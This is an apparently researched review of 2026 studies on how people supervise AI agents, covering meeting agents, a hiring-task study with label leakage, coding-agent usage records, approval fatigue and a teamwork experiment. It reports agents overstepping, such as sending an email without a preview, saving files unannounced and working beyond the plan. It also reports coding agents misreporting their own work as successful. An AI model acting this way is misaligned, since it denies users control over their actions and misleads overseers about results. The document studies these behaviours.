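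An agent may change a conversation even if nobody fears surveillance. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an agent that was either present from the start or available when they wanted it. Being able to begin without the agent gave them room for casual talk. When it was present throughout, they had to manage it as they would a person, with remarks such as "Hold up, Lisa. You will come after I discuss, okay?"

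On the other hand, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, found no drop in conversation. In short online chats, groups of four or five baseball fans predicted the results of 34 games. For each question, an agent in a randomly chosen half of the groups searched the internet and posted relevant facts without being asked. People wrote 0.66 messages per minute on average, with or without the agent.

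Groups with the agent also predicted the winners of games more accurately than groups without it. Their average error was 25% smaller, and they picked the right team 76% of the time, compared with 60%. The agent made no measurable difference to predictions of the total number of runs, though the evidence that it helped more with one kind of prediction than the other is borderline. Three of the paper's four authors work for Unanimous AI, the company behind the chat platform.

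This result limits the surveillance finding more than it contradicts it. The fans were paid strangers who talked for four and a half minutes per question, with no manager in the chat and no hiring decisions to discuss. A message count also doesn't measure whether people were candid. But the fans' agent gave only facts about baseball and cited its sources, while Team Agent commented on people's manners. People may mind a proactive agent less if it contributes to the subject and doesn't comment on their behaviour. A company could test this by switching off the coaching in some of its teams.

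Anthropic advises its customers to work more openly. An agent can use only what people have written where it can read it, so the company makes new channels public to its staff by default and keeps private messages for sensitive matters. This takes away the private channels that people who feel watched would retreat to. If they retreat anyway, the agent has less information and will probably misjudge more situations, which gives them another reason to avoid it. Even at Anthropic, two of the three employees Todorova describes do some of their work with Claude in private channels.

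## Watching people work with agents: delegation, understanding and regret

The Google employees described Team Agent from memory. In three other studies from 2026, researchers watched people work with agents. In two of them, everyone used the same agent for the same tasks, which makes the participants easier to compare. In the third, developers brought work from their own projects.

### A hiring task with a hidden flaw

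For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 employees of a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes for a task that a major US software company had used to assess applicants for a data-science job. Those applicants had several days and could not use AI. The participants used GitHub Copilot's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and thought aloud as they worked.

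The task was to build a prototype model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants had to produce a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. In it, they had to recommend a type of model, show example predictions and discuss what real use would require, and the notebook had to run from start to finish. The data included employees' weekly hours in meetings and on email, but not whether anyone had left. The instructions stated this gap and required participants to deal with it.

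A model of this kind learns from examples with known outcomes, called labels. Here there were none, so somebody had to invent them. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in a single prompt, it made up the labels from the same columns it then used to predict them. This is label leakage, in which the model's inputs already contain the answer. An invented example with six employees shows what goes wrong:

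| Employee | After-hours work per week | Label the agent invents | Model's prediction | What really happens (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 hours | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| B | 3 hours | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| C | 12 hours | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| D | 6 hours | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| E | 11 hours | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| F | 2 hours | Stays | Stays | Stays |

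The agent has assumed that anyone who works more than ten hours a week after hours will leave, and has labeled the employees by that rule. The model gets the after-hours column as an input, so it learns the same rule. Its predictions match all six labels, and the notebook shows 100% accuracy, but they match what really happens for only three of the six employees, which is no better than tossing a coin. Testing a model on employees it has not seen usually guards against inflated accuracy, but it doesn't help here because the same rule produced their labels.

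In the researchers' own trials, the agent reported accuracy of about 90% or more. To get full marks on this point, a participant had to keep the columns used to create the label out of the model, flag them as a problem, or use data from earlier weeks to predict a later week.

Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of the models had label leakage that the people who trained them didn't notice. Only two participants, both data scientists, showed in their later answers that they had spotted or avoided the problem. The language model that helped with the grading also sometimes missed the leakage, and the researchers had to correct its grading.

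Trained scientists make similar mistakes without an agent. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that various kinds of leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a newer count of 648 papers in 30 fields, and warns that language models now write machine-learning code faster than people can review it. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in code from two automated systems, which tended to repeat errors from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. The *SemPipes* check was quick, but it suggests that the fault isn't limited to this hiring task. A newer model than Sonnet 4.6 might warn its user about a circular label, but people would still have trouble with other errors that leave the result looking good.

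### Finished notebooks and understood notebooks

Ma and colleagues graded each notebook for completeness (how much of the required output it contained) and validity (how sound the analysis was). They also scored participants' answers to five questions about their own work: which model they had built, how they had made the labels, which columns the model used, whether the data lacked real labels, and whether the model had label leakage.

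The seven participants who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score. Two designers had complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. One of them sent the agent only two messages, first the task instructions with a request for a plan, and then a question about whether the prototype met all the requirements.

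The researchers also divided participants into eight experts and 12 novices by self-reported data-science experience, confidence and practice. One novice had worked as a software engineer for more than ten years. Experts scored 51% on understanding and novices 22%, though three experts scored zero and no novice scored above 60%. Novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete. Eight of the 20 participants could not say afterwards whether the data included real departures, although the instructions had told them.

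With so few people, the averages are unstable. If one of the experts who scored zero had scored 100%, the experts' average would have been 12.5 points higher. The next section covers usage records, which allow much larger comparisons of experts and novices.

The scoring may also have created part of the trade-off between understanding and completion. The researchers left out questions about steps a participant never reached, so people who built less had fewer difficult questions to get wrong. For example, someone who had not trained a model could not lose points for failing to recognise leakage in it. The time limit contributed too, since a careful participant might have finished the notebook if given an afternoon. But people at work also have deadlines, and a half-finished analysis may be of little use to the person who asked for it.

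Participants who understood more did not produce clearly better analyses. Their notebooks scored 62% on validity, compared with 51% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Understanding might help only later, when somebody has to explain the notebook to managers or change it. A software engineer in the study said it was hard to follow the code when the agent produced a lot at once, "not to mention fix its mistakes".

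After the main task, all participants reviewed a plan and a notebook from a different analysis without using AI. The researchers had planted eight faults in them. More than half of the participants caught most of the faults that were visible in the text itself, but almost nobody caught the ones that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. For example, no one noticed that the notebook reported a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, while the text below it explained what a negative correlation would mean. This suggests that delegation isn't the only reason people miss errors. The students in Lund also struggled to validate code beyond their level, but here even the experts missed a contradiction that required very little data science to understand.

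A larger study found a similar pattern with games. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had 139 people play Connect Four and 111 play Othello. Participants solved one puzzle with an AI assistant that could give the best next move on request, then solved similar puzzles alone. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to play better later (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). People who already see how a puzzle works have more to explain, so the correlation does not show that explaining improves play. The researchers excluded people who called themselves skilled players and recorded everyone's first move before the assistant became available, but a single move is a rough measure of ability.

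### Two data scientists with the same agent

Two of the experts differed considerably in what they delegated, even though both were data scientists with similar scores for expertise and trust in agents.

Participant P20 explored the data, split the problem into parts and directed the agent through them. P20 chose the simplest signal to "keep track of what's going on", and questioned the agent's output when reviewing it. At the end, the notebook was only 12.5% complete, but P20 answered every question about the work correctly and was one of the two people who had recognised or avoided label leakage.

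P20 said that one reason for working this way is that exploring the data builds a "mental map" that suggests ideas and shows where to look when something goes wrong. P20 also said that starting with the AI's version makes a person more involved with what the AI produced than with their own original thought.

P16 pasted in the instructions and handed the whole job to three subagents, copies of the agent that each take a share of the work. P16 chose not to read their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the final output. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," P16 told the researchers, calling this a normal way of working.

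P16 had the knowledge to find the leakage but never got to use it. Delegating everything was not reliably fast either, because the subagents took longer than expected. One of the novices also started several subagents and ran out of time.

Novices had less choice about how to work. One designer spent the session asking the agent questions, such as how to treat employees who had not left by the time the data ended. The designer built almost nothing and could not recall the agent's explanations in detail. Half an hour of asking questions had not taught the designer enough to direct the agent.

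Having agents criticise each other's work did not solve the problem either. A software engineer new to data science tried this and got a complete notebook, but the model in it still had label leakage. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they may have been prone to miss the same errors.

### Trust and stated delegation as poor guides

Before the task, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted agents and how comfortable they felt delegating to them. Those who trusted agents more were more confident afterwards that their output was good (a correlation of 0.68). They also found the work more engaging and were more satisfied with how they had used AI. But their notebooks were not measurably more complete or valid.

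A manager who asks an employee "are you confident in this?" may therefore learn more about the employee's attitude to AI than about the work. The size of the link is uncertain, because a correlation of 0.68 among 20 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. Experts also tended to trust agents more, so part of the confidence may have come from experience rather than trust. Only one participant was both an expert and distrustful, which is too few to separate the two explanations.

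A person can also delegate without trust. The designer with the lowest trust score said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." Their notebook was 63% complete, but they gave their own confidence, success and understanding the lowest possible rating. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that leads to reliance, but this designer relied on the AI without it.

Ma and colleagues also compared what people said about delegation with what they did. Participants rated the role of agents in their typical work on a five-level scale, from 1 (the agent handles a task alone) to 5 (the agent needs continuous human involvement). Two researchers then rated each session on the same scale. The two sets of ratings agreed poorly. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The novices' average gap was about one level. Three experts were less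 involved than they had said, and five were more involved.

Observed delegation was much more strongly correlated with the results. The more a participant led the work, the better they understood it (a correlation of 0.73) and the less complete the notebook was (−0.59).

The mismatch may reflect the task rather than novices misjudging themselves. The question was about their usual work, where a designer may well lead the agent, but the task was unfamiliar data science. Some experts gave the same explanation for their own behaviour. One normally reads only the agent's summaries but worked more manually here because the data were new. The mismatch could also partly reflect how the sessions were rated. The two researchers initially chose the same level for only half of the sessions, though they were never more than one level apart and settled each difference by discussion. However, random disagreement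 would be unlikely to produce a mismatch in one direction for seven novices and in the other direction for none.

The result is a reason for caution about the surveys, in which people rated delegating tasks they only imagined. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) makes this limitation clear by calling its measure *intended* delegation, since nobody handed over a task. The 56 participants, at a university in Milan, chose whether they would reject an AI's output on a similar future task, use it after checking, or delegate fully.

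### Regret when nothing has gone wrong

Participants in the hiring task could still reject the notebook they were left with, but a user cannot reject a message after an agent has sent it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer-science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can open files, run commands and send email. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. They completed five tasks in sessions of about 45 minutes, using invented documents and a test email account.

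The tasks differed in how private the information was, how much an error would matter and whether the user could undo the result. After each one, students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

| Task | Privacy | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
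| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students mentioned this when describing the most confusing or risky part of the task. Students trusted the agent with the assignment about as much as with planning a schedule, even though the assignment had higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people become wary when an action is irreversible and visible to others, but not because of high stakes alone.

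The table understates one difference between these two tasks. The researchers classed the assignment check as irreversible because a student could hand in the wrong file, but OpenClaw only identified the file, and students could check its choice before submitting anything. Students may have cared mainly about whether the agent acted or advised. The study can't separate that from irreversibility or visibility, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would require an experiment that varies each feature separately.

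They use the term "delegation regret" for what happened with the email. The person regrets that the agent did something they would not have authorised. This differs from disappointment with bad work, because the person may think the email was fine. It also differs from "automation surprise", a term from research on pilots whose cockpit systems did something correct but unexpected. In delegation regret, the person understands what the system did and still objects that it went ahead.

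One student thought it was risky to send the email without a second look but said that OpenClaw "did a good job with the information provided". Another admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still wanted a safeguard in case there was something to add or leave out. A person can agree that an agent may send an email without agreeing to a text they have not seen, so this case can still fit the definition even though the student had authorised the sending. Similarly, Google's Team Agent had permission to open the folder with the unfinished poster, but the poster's owner had not agreed to show it to everyone.

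The evidence for regret is weaker than the evidence that students wanted a preview. The survey had questions about confusion and risk but none about regret, and a student can call an action risky without wishing it undone. The email task also got the lowest success rating, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the discontent may have been about quality. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file without telling them, which seems closer to automation surprise than to regret.

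All students did the tasks in the same order, so the experience with the email may have affected their later ratings. The study also tested only one agent, in a version that sends email without asking, so its results don't show that people distrust agents with email in general. But the students, who were new to such agents, objected strongly to this design even though the email went only to a test account. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, 14 considered it more capable, and 15 wanted better previews before it acts.

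### Supervising agents on one's own projects

The developers observed by Park and colleagues already knew their agents and their projects. They had between three and 26 years of experience, and their tasks ranged from fixing order bugs in trading software to building a website that analyses chess mistakes. The researchers started from a framework that the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed for people who supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. It has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They revised it to fit what the developers did and drew:

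| Stage | What the developer does | What usually comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and criteria for success, often revising them with an agent | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Wait, review, or a new plan if something is badly wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or review |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests and tries out the result | Teach, fix by hand or finish |
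| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or wait, then review again |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction personally | Review |
| Update assets | Saves instructions and lessons for later tasks (optional) | The next plan |

In Sheridan's framework, a supervisor first makes a plan and then teaches it to the machine by translating it into commands. A coding agent can follow a plan written in ordinary language, so, as one developer said, "the planning itself was the teaching". Teaching became a separate stage only after something had gone wrong.

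Waiting is a new stage, which developers distinguished from monitoring. Some used the time to plan work for another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Developers who wait see less of how the agent reached its result, so they have to do more of the checking in the review. P16 planned to wait and then review in the hiring task, but had no time left for the review.

Park and colleagues then used the framework to study 102 Reddit discussions among developers from May to August 2026, with nearly 13,000 comments. In the first 30 discussions, they found 1,114 passages about supervision. About a third concerned review, and fewer than 4% concerned fixing code by hand. These shares don't show how developers spend their time, because the researchers picked the discussions with the most passages about supervision, and developers who accept everything an agent produces have little to write about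 supervising it.

Many commenters wanted agents to stay within the plan. One said that work outside it is a problem "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own", a complaint that closely resembles delegation regret. Some tried to prevent such extra work by listing the files an agent could change or defining in advance when it should stop. Commenters also checked for repetitive or needlessly complicated code in programs that already worked.

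Others worried about losing their understanding of code they hadn't written. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head", much as P20 explored the data to build a mental map. These developers gave up some speed to keep understanding their programs. They also tried to limit the slowdown by putting more effort into planning and having other agents do the first review. Some had models from different companies review each other's work because they expected the models to miss different problems.

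The study can't show whether any of this works, because Park and colleagues did not measure errors or code quality, and the commenters reported their own success. The framework may also have influenced the results for the observed developers, who saw Sheridan's stages before drawing their own. They added waiting and manual fixes, which are not among Sheridan's stages, but without his example they might have divided their work quite differently.

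### Being watched, thinking aloud and running out of time

People may behave differently because they know researchers are studying them. This is often called the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at a factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all from health research. Across eight studies of people who knew they were being observed or studied, the odds of the measured behaviour were about 21% higher on average, but the results varied so much that the reviewers do not treat this as a general estimate.

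An observer in the room probably affects participants' behaviour more than a camera does. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, combined nine studies that asked participants whether a camera had changed their behaviour, and about 15% said it had. The paper suggests that human observers have a larger effect, but the comparison is rough. In the hiring study, a researcher sat with each participant for about two hours.

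Being observed could have made people check more carefully than usual, in which case label leakage might be even more common in ordinary work. But no decisions depended on these notebooks, and people might check more when their own job or a colleague's is affected. We can't tell from the study which effect was stronger.

Thinking aloud can also affect the results. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes an analysis of 94 studies, which found that just saying thoughts aloud did not generally change performance, but having to explain them improved it. Ma and colleagues asked participants to narrate their "reasoning, decisions, and any confusion", which comes close to asking for an explanation. Participants may therefore have understood their work better than if they had worked in silence.

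Thinking aloud also makes tasks take about 20% longer, according to MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, a summary from a company that studies usability testing. At that rate, in 30 minutes participants would get through only about 25 minutes' worth of silent work. Someone directing each step would lose more of this time than someone waiting for an agent, which works at the same speed whether its user talks or not. This could have made the hands-on participants' notebooks look even less complete by comparison.

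All three studies ended after a single session, so they can't show whether students would stop minding unannounced emails as they got used to the agent, or whether understanding saves time later. Ma and colleagues propose having participants continue the task on their own and then defend their work in front of others. That would test whether someone like P20 eventually catches up, and whether the designers with complete notebooks could answer questions about what was in them.

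## Usage records: how often people approve, interrupt and decide

Companies that run coding agents keep records of how people use them over many months. In 2026 Anthropic published three analyses of records from Claude Code, its coding agent. For the first two, the researchers counted events such as approvals and had a Claude model read the transcripts and judge things like a task's difficulty. They did not read customers' conversations themselves. Anthropic sells Claude Code and decides which figures to publish.

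### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code's default was to ask the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

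The rates of automatic approval and interruption can both rise if people change how they supervise. Suppose Claude is about to delete a test that the user wants to keep. Someone who approves each step can say no at the permission prompt, without interrupting. Someone who has switched on automatic approval has to notice the mistake and stop Claude partway through. Anthropic concludes that many experienced users have moved from approving steps to watching and stepping in, and that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

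A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose that the switch to automatic approval caused the whole rise, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. Users would then have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve by hand and 21% when they don't:

- New users: 80% × 1% + 20% × 21% = 5%
- Experienced users: 60% × 1% + 40% × 21% = 9%

A 21-fold difference seems too large. Another possible cause, according to Anthropic, is that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more human input.

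Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than correction. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before 750 sessions, so they appear only in the figures for new users. The rates for new and experienced users could therefore differ even if nobody changed their habits.

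Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This count is per session, so it doesn't contradict the rise per turn. But people may also step in less as they gain experience with an agent, perhaps because the agent has improved.

Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models. It could see some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, so people may supervise individual actions least on the tasks where an agent has the most chances to make a mistake.

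### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each as the user's or Claude's. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

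Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took an average of about 10 actions per prompt, with about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

These percentages count trivial and important decisions equally. In Ma and colleagues' hiring task, the agent chose a rule for inventing the missing labels. That choice could look like an execution detail, but it made the reported accuracy meaningless. A user could make most of the planning decisions and still unknowingly leave the most important choice to the agent.

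### Expertise and success

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. The rating depended on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude corrected the other more. Under this definition, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a script must follow.

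Experts' prompts triggered about 12 actions each, and novices' prompts about five. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, each step up the scale from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions. Over all four steps, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

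Success also rose with expertise. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
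| Failure with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Occupation mattered less. People in software-related jobs had verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else.

Part of the link between expertise and success comes from how they were measured, because both were rated from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more, which makes the user look like a novice. Adjusting for the type of task doesn't fix this. A better test would measure expertise separately, for example from the user's work history.

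These results seem to conflict with the hiring study, in which novices had more complete notebooks than experts. The hiring study's time limit may explain some of the difference. The studies also measured different things. A notebook with label leakage that runs without errors and pleases its user could count as a verified success in Anthropic's records. The company acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone later used the code.

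### Permission prompts and plans

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

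The 97% approval rate could come from careful users or careless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. A careful user refuses those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but don't fit the task. A careless user refuses 30 harmless ones and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both have approved 97%. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know which prompts were for dangerous actions.

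Most requests were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Developers may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, many for routine commands. At 100 prompts a day, a 3% rejection rate means a developer refuses three, so people are not approving everything.

There is also evidence that people approve requests out of habit. In a company study, paid testers who were not working on their own projects approved most of the dangerous requests they saw. Most of the careful code reviewers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they often approved some type of action without close review.

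For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked depended on the risk of the action, their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time available. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue.

Probably both explanations are true and one leads to the other. After a long run of safe requests, people come to see reading them as a waste of time, so they approve the rare dangerous one without reading it.

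By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and 25% of sessions started with prompts switched off. The approval rate covers only requests that produced a prompt, so it provides little information about people who no longer wanted to be asked.

Anthropic sees the 39% rejection rate as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, since a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has changed anything. But a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). People could therefore reject plans far more often than permission prompts even if they examined each step no more closely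 than each prompt.

People may also reject a plan just to get a better version of it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The records also don't show whether people reject the right plans, but experiments covered in a later section have tested this.

Anthropic used the 97% figure to argue for a change to its product. The August article announced that a second model would check actions by default instead of the user, so the company had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists this automatic checking as the starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The earlier records come from a period with a different default, so someone who had automatic approval in 2025 had usually chosen it. A new user today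 may have it only because they never changed the settings.

### Records from outside Anthropic

The best independent comparison is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford University researchers of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions. The sessions came from developers who had installed a logging tool and made their logs public. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That is close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

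Users were far more likely to object after Claude had finished than to interrupt it. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Interruptions are therefore a small part of how people supervise agents, and a rise from 5% to 9% could leave total supervision almost unchanged.

Anthropic reported in February that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford found the opposite, with Claude asking in only about 3% of turns. The results may differ because the Stanford researchers seem to have counted only the questions Claude asked through a special tool, not those in its ordinary replies.

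Their data support the idea that people pay attention to plans. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of all actions. Some of these interruptions may be plan rejections, the same behaviour that Anthropic measured.

In the Stanford records, developers kept 59% of the code that agents wrote when they saved a set of changes. They kept 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code. The higher share could mean that the code was better or that developers checked it less. A scanning program found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of the saved code. This difference makes better code a less likely explanation, though the projects may also have differed.

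About 16% of the sessions in the sample come from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which a developer abandoned everything the agent produced might be missing, so the true share of code that people keep is probably lower than the reported share.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, over a quarter of them from an earlier version of the Stanford collection. They used a model to find 16,118 cases in which a developer had objected. In 23% of these cases the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying it had succeeded when it hadn't. Such false reports could mislead any analysis in which a model judges success from a transcript, though Anthropic's requirement of firm evidence offers some protection. The logs showed a resolution in only 9% of cases, but they wouldn't show one if developers fixed the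 code themselves without mentioning it.

*The productivity impact of coding agents*, which Schulz wrote for the maker of the coding program Cursor, summarises a University of Chicago study of tens of thousands of Cursor users. Developers with more years of experience accepted the agent's edits more often and were more likely to plan before generating code. Schulz suggests that they may give better instructions, choose more clearly defined tasks or feel more able to judge the result. This resembles Anthropic's finding about automatic approval, but Anthropic measured experience with the agent, not years of programming.

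*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI study of how much work people hand to the company's agent, Codex. The researchers used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. In a typical week, more than 10% of users had at least three agents running at once at some point. Among OpenAI staff, nearly 29% had five or more.

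Someone running five agents can't follow every command as it happens, so Anthropic's description of experienced users as people who watch and step in may fit those running one agent better than those running several.

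## Randomised and controlled experiments: adding an AI to a team, or calling it a colleague

Usage records show that experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they don't show whether experience is the cause. In experiments, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, or give people identical work and change only what they say about its author. Most of these experiments measured output, such as the quality of a proposal or the number of advertisements. Fewer measured how people treated the AI, and their sessions lasted a day at most.

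### Individuals, pairs and a chatbot at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) describes an experiment with 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day in an online workshop developing an idea, such as a new product or package, to meet a real need in their business unit. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The researchers gave about half of the individuals and half of the pairs a chatbot built on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July workshop. Both models are now several generations old.

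Experts who didn't know which proposals involved AI scored them from 1 to 10. The table compares each group with individuals who had no AI, in standard deviations, which express a difference relative to the usual spread of scores:

| Group | Proposals | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 154 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Pairs without AI | 115 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
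| Individuals with AI | 155 | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pairs with AI | 126 | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

An increase of 0.37 standard deviations is about 10% on the experts' scale. It would lift an average proposal above roughly 64% of those from people working alone without AI.

The paper concludes that individuals with AI matched pairs without it. The individuals scored slightly higher, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than 0.2, so the true difference could favour either group. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

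The paper uses that 0.15 to estimate how far AI replaces a colleague. If AI adds 0.15 for a pair and 0.37 for an individual, about 40% of the individual's gain comes from help that would also benefit a pair. The other 60% would then come from AI doing what a human partner normally does. The paper calls this split indicative. If the true gain for pairs were zero, the 60% share would rise to 100%.

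A company that replaced pairs with individuals might also lose some of its best ideas. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from individuals without AI. Individuals with AI did only slightly better than those without. But the evidence that pairs with AI produce more top ideas than individuals with AI is borderline.

The effect on expertise was clearer. When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. This difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Employees who rarely developed new products also gained 0.32 standard deviations from using AI alone, while working in a pair without AI hardly helped them.

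These findings concern the proposals and don't show that a commercial employee learned any chemistry. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the chatbot's sentences in their final text, so part of the proposals' balance may have come from the chatbot. The paper leaves open whether people gain knowledge this way or only use the chatbot's for the day.

Participants also had to choose the best of five initial ideas to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for the groups with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The chatbot may have praised whatever people suggested, or people may have thought less about ideas they had not come up with themselves. The groups with AI still ended up with better ideas because their five initial ideas were better on average.

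The emotional results come closest to describing a relationship. Participants rated feelings such as enthusiasm and frustration before and after the task, and those with AI became more positive and less negative than people working alone without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* takes this as a sign that AI can provide some of the social benefits of a teammate. But people can also enjoy working with a good tool, and the ratings don't show whether anyone felt they had company. The employees had signed up to learn about generative AI, so those who worked without it may have been disappointed. Participants gave their first ratings after being assigned to a group, so comparing the two ratings should remove any initial disappointment, but not boredom that set in later.

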